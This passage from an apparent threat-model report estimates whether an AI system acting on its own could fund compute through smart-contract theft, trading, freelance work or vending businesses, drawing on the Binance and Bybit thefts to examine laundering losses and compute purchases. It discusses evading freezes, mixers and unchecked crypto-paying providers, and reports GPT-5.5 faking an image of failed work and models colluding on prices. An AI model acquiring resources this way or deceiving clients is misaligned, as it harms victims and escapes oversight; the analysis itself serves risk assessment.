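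The total that thieves take gives a rough upper limit on this source of income. According to PYMNTS's *Security Chief Warns of AI’s Outsized Threat to DeFi*, hackers took more than $1.1 billion in a year from decentralised finance (DeFi), the financial services that run on smart contracts, including $293 million in one theft in April 2026. At $2 per GPU-hour, $1.1 billion would rent about 63,000 GPUs for a year, but only if one thief took all of it and lost nothing in cashing out. Better AI could raise the total by finding flaws that humans miss, but it could also scare depositors away. The money held in DeFi fell by more than $20 billion in the early months of 2026, partly because of hacks and partly because cryptocurrency prices fell.

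### Trading and the square-root law

Financial markets are far larger than DeFi, and trading in them is legal. But large trades move the price. Someone buying many shares has to pay progressively more for them, and this market impact reduces the profit.

Impact grows roughly with the square root of the size of the trade:

impact = Yσ√(Q/V).

Q is the size of the trade, V is the value of all trading in that asset on a normal day, σ is the asset's daily volatility (its typical daily price move) and Y is a constant near 1. If a share typically moves 2% a day, buying 1% of its daily volume raises the price by about 0.2%. Buying four times as much only doubles the impact. Large traders usually split an order into many small pieces, and the law describes the effect of the whole order.

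This square-root law is one of the more reliable regularities in finance. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) lists earlier studies that found exponents between 0.5 and 0.7 for American, Spanish and British shares. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) reports that in Tokyo the exponent stays close to one half from stock to stock, even where other features of the trading differ. *Market Impact* (2022) reports that the law also holds for Bitcoin. But *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) restricts it to orders that are a small share of the volume and that traders execute neither very fast nor very slowly.

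Suppose a trader can predict that a price will rise by α, the trader's edge. The profit from a trade is then

αQ − YσQ√(Q/V).

The first term grows in proportion to Q, but the second grows faster, so there is a best size. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Q/V = (2α / 3Yσ)².

With α = 0.5%, σ = 2% and Y = 1, the best trade is about 2.8% of daily volume. At that size, price impact reduces the trader's edge by two thirds, leaving one third. The split at the best trade size is the same for any values of α, σ and Y. The results for a share with $1 billion of daily trading are as follows.

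| Size of trade | Edge left after impact | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.48% | $480 |
| $10 million | 0.30% | $30,000 |
| $27.8 million | 0.17% | $46,300 |
| $62.5 million | 0% | $0 |
| $100 million | −0.13% | −$132,000 |

A small trader with this edge would hardly notice the impact. Starting with $100,000 and making one such trade a day, they would double their money in about seven months. Once they had $28 million, more money would not increase their profit from this share, and to earn more they would have to find the same edge elsewhere. Successful funds reach this limit too. The hedge fund Medallion, for example, pays out profits instead of growing indefinitely.

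The maximum profit is proportional to the cube of the edge. With an edge of 0.05% instead of 0.5%, the best trade would earn $46 instead of $46,300. The value of Y matters less. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026), a study of Apple shares over 178 trading days, found a value of 0.69, which would roughly double the maximum profit. The study's bias-corrected value was 0.34, which would make the best trade 24% of daily volume, well outside the range where the law is reliable. The formula also slightly underestimates profit, because it assumes the whole order trades at the final price, although the first pieces are cheaper.

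An AI trader that could predict daily moves of 0.5% in many shares would make a fortune before it reached these limits. A trading loop can also grow without buying compute, since profits can fund larger trades. Evidence so far suggests that general-purpose language models have no such predictive edge.

### Results of AI trading

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, had six models trade shares in 56 large American companies in replays of 2020, 2022 and most of 2026. None of the 91 runs earned a statistically significant return beyond what the market and common investment styles, such as buying recent winners, would explain. In the median run, the market and these styles accounted for 78% of the return. The models' individual decisions did about as well as picking a random share from the same sector on the same day, and a simple rule that followed price trends made more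 money than any of the models.

Tests on past market data can easily make an AI system look skilled at trading. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how shares had moved during 2022 without giving it any data, and its answers had a correlation of 0.69 with what happened, presumably because it had read about that year in training. Timing errors can also inflate results. A rule that trades on company news appeared to earn 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by date, but it lost 0.07% per trade when it could use each headline only after publication.

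One good run is also weak evidence of skill, because luck affects the results. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, more than half the gap between the best and worst models in 2026.

The contests with real money have the same weakness. In Alpha Arena, which ended in November 2025, six models each started with $10,000 and traded cryptocurrencies. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that the contest lasted just over two weeks and that all the models received the same prompts. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Qwen3 Max finished first with $12,231 and GPT-5 last with $4,126. Together, the six accounts lost about 30%. A Qwen model also made the largest profit in a live currency-market test described in HKU Business School's *Testing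 AI in the Real World*, but two contests are too few to show that Qwen is better at trading.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers a much larger sample of 3,505 accounts. In each account, a Qwen model traded 12 speculative cryptocurrencies with the user's own money for 21 days in February and March 2026. The models made about 100 decisions per account per day and showed no ability to predict whether prices would rise or fall. A later group of AI traders, most using simulated money, lost money and did worse than the human retail traders in the comparison.

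*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that looks better. Its simulated account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 index gained 14.4%. However, the account used fixed fallback rules, so its return does not test the language models' judgment. It also fell further from its peak than the index fund did. The system favours shares that have recently risen, which may explain much of the gain in a rising market.

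Compute is a minor cost for a trader like Wang's, which made only about 43 decisions over the 2026 period. Spending more on compute buys more decisions, which is useless without an edge. These tests leave open whether other AI systems could have an edge. Wang used small and mid-sized models, public news and some of the most closely watched companies in the world. A stronger model with private data might do better in a neglected market, and its owner would have good reason to keep the result secret.

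### Paid work and small businesses

An AI system could also earn money by selling its work, which requires neither a victim, as hacking does, nor an edge over other traders. The Remote Labor Index tests how much freelance work AI can do to a professional standard. Its 240 projects include product design, animation, architecture and data analysis, and human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects. Less than eight months earlier, the best score had been 2.5%.

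The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the projects' combined value at $144,000, or $600 each on average. If clients paid in full for acceptable work and nothing for the rest, and success did not depend on a project's price, the models would have earned the following amounts.

| Model | Success rate | Average income per project | Spending limit per project | Return if it spent the limit |
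|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 | 0.75 |

The Center for AI Safety set the budgets high enough that most projects would finish without using them up, so the true returns are higher than these figures. The best model is not necessarily the most profitable, since Fable 5 succeeded almost twice as often as Opus 4.8 but had three times the budget.

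A freelancer whose clients reject five jobs out of six would soon run out of clients. An AI system could try to submit only its good work, but it would need to know which work was good. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, which approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted only 6.3%. Even if the automated judge had approved every acceptable project, clients would have rejected about two thirds of the projects it approved. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a 3D model that it had failed to build properly. A real freelancer could lose their account for doing that.

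The models did no worse on projects that had taken the human professionals longer, so an operator hoping to earn money this way could choose large, well-paid jobs. The index also counts slightly worse work as a failure, though a client might accept it at a much lower price.

Running a business requires steady judgment over a long period. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs, an AI system manages a simulated vending machine for a year. It orders stock, sets prices and deals with suppliers who may overcharge or fail to deliver. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a good human strategy would make about $63,000 a year, far more than the models do.

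In a version where several models compete, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Whether such a business makes money depends heavily on the price of running the model. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* lists a starting balance of $500 and 60 to 100 million output tokens per run. If a competing model used that many tokens, its output would cost $600 to $1,000 at $10 per million, the price of Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gervais and Zhou's study. At $100 per million, the price in the benchmark's instructions, the output would cost $6,000 to $10,000, most of the income.

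Real customers can be harder to deal with than simulated ones. When Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its office, the shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claude into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic later tried again with newer models and different instructions. Even a perfectly run vending machine can sell only to the people who pass it, and expanding means paying for more machines and people to fill them.

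### What happens when everyone has the same AI

A test of a single AI worker leaves out the competition it would face. Suppose clients pay human designers $600 for a job, and an AI system can do it for $50 in compute, including the cost of failed attempts. The only seller with such a system could charge $500 and earn a return of 10. A second seller with an equally good system could take its customers by charging $450. With enough sellers, the price falls towards $50 and the return towards 1, leaving almost nothing to reinvest. A criminal or an AI system with extra costs, such as laundering money or moving between hosts, would start losing money before its lawful competitors did.

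The models running the competing vending machines could email each other under pseudonyms, and they began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Sellers might sometimes keep such agreements, but each gains by breaking one while the others keep it.

In trading, an AI system that reads the news well gains little if competitors have already read it and acted, because their trades remove the opportunity to profit. In Wang's data for 2026, an hour after a headline appeared, there was no measurable price movement left to profit from.

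Prices can stay above the cost of compute if chips are too scarce to meet demand. But then other users will bid up the rent on a GPU that earns $20 an hour, so it will not stay at $2. Most of the profit would go to companies that own chips or have long contracts for them, and someone who rents by the hour would still get a return near 1.

Large returns therefore depend on having a better system than everyone else, or cheaper compute. A lead may not last long; the three models that beat the previous record on the Remote Labor Index came from two companies, and anyone with an account could soon offer clients similar work. A developer that kept its best model to itself might stay ahead for longer, and would already have the chips to run it.

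The returns below leave out any loss in cashing out.

| Source of income | Evidence | Return on compute | Capacity limit | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking smart contracts | Simulated attacks on 2,849 recent contracts (Xiao and colleagues) | 1.06, or about 0.53 with one equal rival | About 475 new targets a month in the sample; about $1.1 billion a year from all DeFi hacks (PYMNTS) | Each flaw pays roughly once; new contracts bring new flaws |
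| Trading | 91 replays (Wang) and six live accounts (ForkLog) | No reliable profit from skill | About 2.8% of an asset's daily volume with a 0.5% edge | Daily, until others find the same edge |
| Freelance work | 240 past projects (Center for AI Safety) | At least 0.6 to 1.0 | Demand from clients, at prices that fall as more AI systems compete | High if clients are satisfied, but they would reject most of the work |
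| Running a vending machine | Simulated year with competitors (Vending Times) | Very roughly 1 to 18, depending on token prices | About $63,000 a year for a good human strategy (Epoch AI) | Continuous, but growth needs more machines |

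## What is lost when stolen cryptocurrency is cashed out

Xiao and colleagues valued the coins stolen in their simulated thefts at full market price. A real thief gets less, because cashing out takes time, and along the way some coins get frozen and middlemen take a cut. These losses matter whether the thief is a criminal, a state or an AI system acting on its own.

### Why stolen coins are not yet money

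Bitcoin and most other cryptocurrencies have public ledgers that show the amount and time of every transfer between addresses (the equivalent of account numbers), but not the owners' names. After a theft, tracing firms such as Elliptic and TRM Labs label the addresses that received the coins, then follow each later transfer and label the receiving addresses too. Exchanges buy this information and check customers' deposits against it. A thief who sends coins from a labelled address to a large exchange therefore risks losing them and being identified.

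Exchanges' checks have gaps. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, learned that a Russian who launders cryptocurrency for North Korea's weapons programme had an account at the exchange HTX. Checks can also come late. According to The Record's *Binance, Huobi freeze some cryptocurrency stolen in $100 million Harmony hack*, Binance and Huobi froze $1.4 million of the stolen coins months after the theft, when Elliptic alerted them. The thieves had used a mixer, a service that pools many people's coins to hide who owns which, but Elliptic traced the coins through it.

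Stablecoin issuers have a stronger power. A stablecoin is usually a smart contract, and its issuer can make the contract block all transfers from a particular wallet. The thief can still see the coins but can't move them. Bitcoin and ether, the main coin of the Ethereum network, have no issuer, so a thief can keep moving them between addresses but still has to find a buyer.

### The Binance theft of October 2026

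On October 29, 2026, hackers emptied the internet-connected wallets of Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blames a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that the hackers moved the coins out on ten blockchains, taking most of the coins within about 20 minutes. Tether froze $971 million of its stablecoin, USDT, 37 minutes after the main sweep, and Circle froze $823 million of its own, USDC, three minutes later, bringing the total frozen to about $1.8 billion.

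By the next day, the frozen total was nearly $2.7 billion, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*. The Arbitrum Security Council froze part of this. The council is a committee with emergency powers over Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum. A coin without an issuer is presumably less safe for a thief to hold on a network where a committee can intervene.

Published estimates of the theft's size differ partly because prices moved. TRM Labs valued the coins at $6.36 billion when they left Binance and at $6.23 billion when it reported on them, according to EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026). Elliptic put the total at $6.43 billion, according to Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026).

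Estimates of the amount frozen differ because they cover different things. On October 30, Binance put the total at about $3 billion, which EconoTimes' *Binance Says Partners Froze About $3 Billion in Stolen Assets After Hack* (2026) attributes to several partners working together. Elliptic's figure is $2.85 billion. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) gives more than $2.9 billion, which covers everything the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return by November 23. Depending on the source, the frozen share is between 42% and 48% of the theft. The earlier loop examples use a loss of 44%, based on Elliptic's figures.

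It is harder to say where the rest went. *El botín de Binance* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that Elliptic still saw $3.11 billion at the addresses used in the theft by about November 6. By November 22, $2.35 billion remained in wallets linked to the attack, according to *Binance hack* (Radar Digital, 2026). In this table, the October figures come from TRM Labs and the November figures from Elliptic. The last row is each firm's total minus the first two rows.

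| | October 30 | November 6 | November 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | $2.7 billion | $2.85 billion | $2.85 billion |
| Not frozen, in wallets linked to the theft | $2.4 billion | $3.1 billion | $2.35 billion |
| Remainder | $1.3 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.2 billion |

TRM Labs' $2.4 billion includes only coins that no issuer can freeze, so its remainder probably contains other coins the thieves still held. On Elliptic's figures, the remainder grew by about $750 million between November 6 and November 22. The thieves moved some of that money. CoinLab's *Binance hackers mix 2,310 BTC ($149M) through coinjoins* (2026) reports that they had sent 488,000 ether out of the original wallets by about November 20. If Elliptic used current prices, falling prices also explain some of the increase.

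The thieves also lost value as the price of bitcoin fell. On November 7, about 2,300 of their bitcoin were worth $175 million, according to EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026). Two weeks later, CoinLab valued 2,310 bitcoin at $149 million, about 15% less per coin. A thief who has to wait before selling risks a fall in the price of every coin, although prices can also rise.

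The thieves had mixed only a small share of the stolen coins by then. CoinLab put all mixing since November 1 at $149 million, about 2.3% of the theft, and about 90% of it took place in the last four days. The thieves still had to sell the mixed coins to turn them into money.

By November 12, the Justice Department had court permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the frozen coins (Greig, 2026, *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*). On November 23 it filed to forfeit more than $1.1 billion, which would transfer ownership to the government. Casiano (2026), in *US moves to recover over $1B in crypto*, identifies these coins as USDC, so Circle evidently froze more after its first $823 million.

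### Frozen, recovered, traceable and spendable

Reports on thefts like this one often confuse four quantities:

- Frozen coins are coins that the thief can no longer move.
- Recovered coins are back with the victim.
- Traceable coins are at addresses that investigators have linked to the theft.
- Spendable money is what the thief has after selling coins and paying everyone who helped.

On October 30, Binance told CBS News (*How hard is it to recover the $6.3 billion hackers stole*, 2026) that it had begun recovering assets for its users. Four weeks later it let customers withdraw their cryptocurrency again. Binance guaranteed that customers' assets were fully backed, which a company can achieve with its own money. It had not confirmed how much of the stolen cryptocurrency it had received, according to Radar Digital, although the headline of Cabral's *Binance lifts crypto withdrawal freeze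 as '$6.3bn theft recovery complete'* (2026) could suggest that all of it had come back.

Frozen coins are a loss to the resource loop even if the victim never gets them back, because the thief cannot spend them unless a court or issuer releases them.

Traceable coins are more ambiguous, because the thief controls them and may find a buyer who doesn't care where they came from, but the ledger keeps the evidence for as long as it exists. Thieves took about 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex in August 2016. In early 2022, US authorities traced coins worth more than $3.6 billion to a couple in New York and seized them, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. At the prices of the time, that was about 80% of the stolen bitcoin. Whoever held the stolen bitcoin had been very rich on paper for more than five years but had sold little of it.

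The amount of spendable money matters most for buying compute, although some providers also accept cryptocurrency. It is also the one quantity outsiders cannot measure, because the ledger shows coins going to a new address but not whether anyone paid for them, or how much.

### Bybit, where almost nothing could be frozen

The largest theft before Binance was from the exchange Bybit, on February 21, 2025. TRM Labs' *The Bybit Hack* puts the loss at about $1.5 billion in Ethereum tokens, and the firm later estimated it at $1.46 billion. North Korean hackers were responsible for this theft too.

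Two months later, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that Bybit and its partners had frozen 3.8% of the stolen funds (about $56 million), investigators had lost track of 27.6% (about $400 million), and 68.6% (about $1 billion) remained traceable.

The share frozen at Bybit was therefore less than a tenth of the share at Binance, mainly because of the type of coin stolen. The Bybit thieves had mostly ether, which has no issuer to freeze it. The Binance thieves took whatever was in the wallets, including a great deal of USDT and USDC, and lost much of it within the hour. If only 3.8% of the $6.36 billion had been frozen, as at Bybit, they would have lost about $240 million instead of $2.7 billion or more.

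This difference alone can decide whether a loop grows. A 44% loss cuts the fictional thief's gain from 1.5 to 0.84, which is below 1, so the loop shrinks. A 3.8% loss cuts it only to 1.44. The 44% applies to one mixture of coins and is not a general rate, because a thief can choose what to steal. Issuers may also get faster at freezing stolen coins, which would make stablecoins an even worse target.

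Later reports on Bybit are less precise. In 2026, Coin360 reported, citing security firms, that the thieves had laundered more than $1 billion of the Bybit money. It also cited a claim by the security company CertiK that thieves had laundered 86% of the funds in one major case within a month. If that case is Bybit, "laundered" can't mean "untraceable", because investigators could still trace 68.6% a month later. It may only mean that the thieves had exchanged the coins for others and spread them over many wallets. The $1 billion figure is ambiguous in the same way, so it is best read as an upper estimate of how much had become hard to trace.

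### What share a thief keeps, and how long it takes

Buyers of stolen coins want a discount because they take on the work of selling them and the risk of arrest. According to Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX whom Greig quotes, TraderTraitor typically hands stolen coins to Chinese money launderers immediately, for a lump sum or a percentage. Barnhart gives no rate. The launderers will presumably pay less for coins that may take a year to sell.

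The share a thief has kept by a given date can be written as

K = (1 − f) × s × (1 − d),

where f is the share frozen, s the share of the remaining coins that the thief has sold and d the discount, including fees. For the discount, 10% to 40% is an assumption, and the results depend on it.

The Bybit theft is the best guide to s. After two months, investigators had lost track of 27.6% of the coins, or 29% of those not frozen. If the thieves had sold exactly these coins, s would be 29%. They would have kept 0.96 × 0.29 × 0.9, or about 25% of the total, with a discount of 10%, and 17% with a discount of 40%. After a year or more, s might be anywhere from 70%, if the thieves had sold about $1 billion, to 100%.

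| Theft | Frozen | Kept after two months | Kept after a year or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost all ether, like Bybit | 4% | 17–25% | 40–87% |
| Many stablecoins, like Binance | 44% | 10–14% | 24–50% |

These ranges could be too high or too low. The thieves may have sold traceable coins to a buyer willing to hold them, and so kept more than the two-month column suggests. They may also still own some of the untraceable coins, or lose coins to a seizure years later, as happened with the bitcoin stolen from Bitfinex.

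The pace of laundering gives another estimate of the delay. At Bybit, about $400 million became untraceable in two months. At that pace, the roughly $3.5 billion that nobody froze at Binance would take about a year and a half to become untraceable. The Binance thieves mixed about $33 million a day for a few days in November. If they could keep that up, they would need about three and a half months to mix everything, and more time to sell it.

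Thieves may not be able to keep cashing out as the sums they steal grow. A mixer hides coins among other people's coins, so it works badly when one customer supplies most of them. After thieves robbed the exchange FTX, they put so much bitcoin through one mixer that an analyst quoted in Blockworks' *Security firms track FTX exploiter through Bitcoin mixer* called it "overheated". Some of the coins they withdrew were the same ones they had deposited, and the analyst's firm believed it had traced the money through the mixer. Demand also limits cashing out. A thief can take $6 billion in 20 minutes, but the number of people willing to buy stolen coins does not grow to match.

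Automation has not removed this limit. Elliptic had traced the Binance coins through 12,000 wallets and more than 40,000 transactions by November 3, and through about 20,000 wallets on 16 networks a few days later. Greig reports that several security firms thought the thieves were using new automated methods, but Elliptic found no evidence that AI agents were making the decisions. Software can easily move coins between wallets. Most of the delay seems to come from finding buyers, and better software may not speed that up much.

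The fictional thief in the first section kept half of the coins' value and cashed out in 10 days. Keeping half is possible in a large theft, but cashing out that quickly is not. Assume the thief still gets $3 in coins for each dollar of compute, and that the coins are ether. If the thief reinvests what is available after two months and never sells the rest, the gain is between 0.5 and 0.75, so the operation shrinks. If the thief waits a year to sell more, the gain is between 1.2 and 2.6, but a full turn takes about 385 days. The operation then takes between nine months and nearly four years to double. By comparison, the computing power of the leading AI companies grows about 3.5-fold a year, doubling in less than seven months.

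A thief could do better than this by spending each batch of money as it arrives or by earning a higher return on compute. A thief who keeps a fraction K of the stolen money needs a return of at least 1/K to break even, which is 4 for one who keeps 25% and 1.15 for one who keeps 87%. GPT-5's measured return of 1.06 on recent smart contracts would be too low even for the thief who keeps 87%.

North Korea's record suggests that large thefts are worthwhile despite the losses from cashing out. According to TRM Labs, its hackers have stolen about $12.8 billion in 100 incidents since 2017, including $9.1 billion in just five of them. However, a state that wants hard currency for weapons can wait years to sell, while a compounding loop needs the proceeds to fund its next round. North Korea's hackers also face little risk of arrest at home.

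### Many small thefts

A small theft is easier to cash out. In September 2020, North Korean hackers stole about $5.4 million from a Slovakian exchange. Several hours later, they opened at least two dozen anonymous accounts on Binance and used them to convert the coins, according to Reuters' *How crypto giant Binance became a hub for hackers*. Anonymous accounts at large exchanges are much harder to get now, but a few buyers could still absorb $5 million.

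Medium-sized thefts attract more attention. Hackers took roughly $300 million from Kelp DAO, a decentralised finance project, in April 2026. Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026) reports that within days, by April 21, they had moved about $175 million into two new wallets and were sending it through services that obscure its origin, while parts of the industry tried to block them. That was more than half the money, but it is weak evidence of how much the hackers eventually sold.

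If issuers and exchanges freeze 5% of the coins from a series of small thefts, and buyers take the rest within two weeks at the same discount of 10% to 40%, the thief keeps between 57% and 86% of the value. With a return of $3 per dollar of compute before these losses, the gain is between 1.7 and 2.6 per cycle of about a month, which would be fast growth. The 5% is a guess based on the low freeze rates at Bybit and Harmony, and it would be too low for a thief who steals mainly stablecoins.

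The number of thefts required would also soon limit such a loop. The median smart contract theft in Huang and colleagues' data was $49,000, so a thief would need about 20 thefts of that size to collect $1 million. AI could make each one cheap to carry out, but the supply of vulnerable contracts is limited. Investigators can also connect thefts when the coins end up in the same wallets, and a long series of small thefts may then get as much attention as one big one.

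North Korean hackers have run something close to this kind of operation. In a campaign called FaceStealer, they used fake video meetings to install malicious software on victims' computers, and stole more than $400 million over 18 months. That is about $22 million a month, or a ninth of what the Bybit thieves made untraceable each month, so laundering capacity probably did not limit the campaign. In November 2026, the FBI and the Justice Department disrupted the campaign's cloud servers.

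Even so, North Korea gets most of its stolen cryptocurrency from rare, large thefts. TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026) attributes 76% of the year's losses up to April to just two attacks, and describes a strategy of a few carefully chosen targets each year. A group with this much experience presumably knows what it loses in cashing out. It seems to prefer a billion dollars that takes a year to sell to many small sums that it could sell in a week, perhaps because it can wait for the money but has few skilled hackers. An AI system that could run thousands of copies of itself might choose many small thefts instead.

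### A thief who needs only compute

A thief who wants GPU-hours may not need cash. Some compute providers accept cryptocurrency, and a few do not ask who the customer is. The thief can pay them directly within minutes of the theft, without going through a broker or a bank. This would be especially useful to an AI system acting alone, which could hardly use a bank.

Paying a provider directly in stolen coins does not necessarily avoid the discount, because the provider has to sell the coins to pay its own bills in ordinary money. If it expects to lose 10% to 40% of their value in the sale, it would have to charge between $2.22 and $3.33 for a GPU-hour that costs other customers $2. A provider that does not check where coins come from would charge the normal price at first, but might start checking after an exchange froze its account.

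Stablecoins carry an extra risk for the provider, because the issuer can freeze them after they change hands. The provider might then cut off the customer whose payment had become worthless. Ether and bitcoin don't carry this risk, and a thief with a few thousand dollars' worth might never attract attention. But the $3.5 billion that nobody froze at Binance would rent about 200,000 GPUs for a year at $2 an hour each, and any provider would notice an order that large.

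## Whether money can buy large amounts of compute quickly

The calculations so far have used a rent of $2 per GPU-hour. By late 2026, most AI chips cost more than that to rent. On November 28, the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, rented for $2.95 an hour, and the B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, rented for $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

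At $2.95 an hour, the fictional thief's operation hardly grows. Each GPU-hour still brings in $6 in stolen coins, or $3 after cashing out, so the loop gain is 3 / 2.95, or about 1.02, instead of 1.5. The operation would take more than three years to double. A B200 is faster than an H100, but it would have to bring in about three times as much per hour to be worth the extra rent.

Published prices vary a good deal. The Ukrainian article *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Sizov, 2026) reports that in early December the B200 rented for $8.92 an hour on the index of the data company Ornn and $6.62 on that of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Advertised prices can also be well above what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour for the H100 in mid-October, 29% more than the price in real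 transactions. A new customer with no time to bargain would probably pay close to the advertised price.

Rents can also change a lot within a few turns of a loop. Over three months, the rent for a B200 rose by 40% on Ornn's index and by 20% on SemiAnalysis's. A 40% rise means each dollar rents 29% less compute, which would cut a loop's gain from 1.5 to 1.07.

### Renting, reserving, buying and building

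Renting by the hour is the quickest way to get compute. Massed Compute's *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand* lists chips from $0.43 an hour, with a one-hour minimum and about 90 seconds of setup. The company can provide whole physical servers in one to three days. Customers need an account and a way to pay, and some providers also check their identity. For a loop that spends tens of thousands of dollars per turn, getting compute therefore adds almost no time to each turn.

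Reserving chips for longer guarantees that they will be available. EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026) describes price data for contracts of one and two years. A provider that sets aside thousands of chips for one customer loses money if that customer stops paying, so it will usually want to know who the customer is, see evidence of funds and take a deposit. Someone with $50 million in laundered cash may find it harder to meet these requirements than to pay for the chips.

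Buying chips costs more upfront than renting them but can pay off quickly. *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), on the Chinese financial site CFi, reports that cloud companies recover the cost of their chips in about nine months. Nine months of rent on a B200 at $8.92 an hour comes to about $58,000. The article also reports that Nvidia has promised up to $118 billion in guarantees for its cloud customers. A lawful company can use such guarantees to borrow money for chips, but a thief has to pay the full price in advance and find somewhere to install them.

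Building a data centre takes the longest. A reader's comment on *AI 134 If Anyone Reads It* quotes SemiAnalysis's account of Colossus 2, a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI began on March 7, 2025, by buying a warehouse in Memphis. By August 22, xAI had installed about 200 megawatts of cooling. Five and a half months is exceptionally fast, and xAI already had a large data centre in the same city. The commenter estimates that a 200-megawatt section, including the buildings, might cost $10 billion.

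The checks in this table are common practice, not fixed rules, and the waits for reserved and purchased chips are rough estimates.

| Method | Price | Shortest commitment | Wait | Typical checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly rental | $2.95 for an H100, $9.52 for a B200 | 1 hour | Minutes, or 1–3 days for physical servers | Account and payment method, sometimes identity |
| Reserved contract | Negotiated | Often 1 or 2 years | Days if chips are free, otherwise months | Company identity, credit, deposit |
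| Buying chips | About $58,000 per B200 | None, but the cost takes about 9 months to recover | Weeks to months, plus installation | Buyer and destination, because of export controls |
| Building a data centre | About $10 billion per 200 megawatts | Years | About 6 months at the very fastest | Lenders, electricity companies and planning authorities |

Including its share of the server's power, a B200 draws up to about 1.8 kilowatts, so 200 megawatts can power roughly 111,000 of them. A price of $10 billion works out to $90,000 per chip, or about 13 months' rent at $9.52 an hour. If an owner rented out every chip at that rate and reinvested the profits, the stock of chips would double in about 14 months, given the running costs ($0.50 an hour) and failure rate (2% a month) assumed earlier. This resource loop needs no AI capability, but it works only while rents stay high and the owner can find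 sites with enough electricity.

### What $1 billion buys

At an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, $1 billion buys 400 million GPU-hours, enough to run about 45,700 GPUs for a year. It buys less at the late-2026 prices from EconoTimes. By the earlier estimates, the hackers who took $6.36 billion from Binance in October 2026 could keep $1.5 billion to $3.2 billion of it after a year or more of cashing out, so a thief could have a budget this large.

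| Chip | Price per hour | GPU-hours for $1 billion | GPUs for a year | GPUs for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | 339 million | 38,700 | 157,000 |
| H200 | $6.88 | 145 million | 16,600 | 67,300 |
| B200 | $9.52 | 105 million | 12,000 | 48,600 |
| B300 | $10.85 | 92 million | 10,500 | 42,700 |

The H100 may be the best value for a buyer who doesn't need the newest hardware. The H200 calculates at the same speed and costs more than twice as much, but it has more memory, which matters for running large models. A B200 is a little more than twice as fast as an H100 at the same numerical precision, but costs over three times as much. It also has more memory and can save time by using less precise numbers, so whether it is better value than the H100 depends on the AI model.

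Bengio and colleagues put the cost of training a frontier model at about $500 million and projected that it would rise to between $1 billion and $10 billion. A $1 billion budget would therefore cover two training runs at $500 million each, one at $1 billion, or a tenth of one at $10 billion. That budget would also have to cover failed runs and the many smaller experiments that come before a large one.

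Even with $1 billion, a thief could not match the computing power of a leading AI company, though they could run a great many copies of an existing model. Epoch AI's list *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts Colossus 2 first as of September, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers. That is enough to run about 525,000 B200s if it contained no other chips. Renting that many would cost about $44 billion a year, while $1 billion would rent 12,000 for a year, or about 2% as many.

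### Why a budget is not a cluster

Training a large model requires chips that can exchange data very quickly. In a common method, each group of chips works on a different batch of examples and calculates how the model's weights should change. The groups then combine their results, update the weights and start on the next batch. They do this many thousands of times, and a group that finishes early has to wait for the others.

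One set of changes to a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, at two bytes per weight. Sending it takes about 40 seconds over a 400-gigabit link, the kind used inside AI clusters, and about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit internet connection. Engineers reduce the delay by splitting the data among many links and by other methods, and some training methods exchange data less often. But chips scattered among ordinary data centres would still sit idle much of the time.

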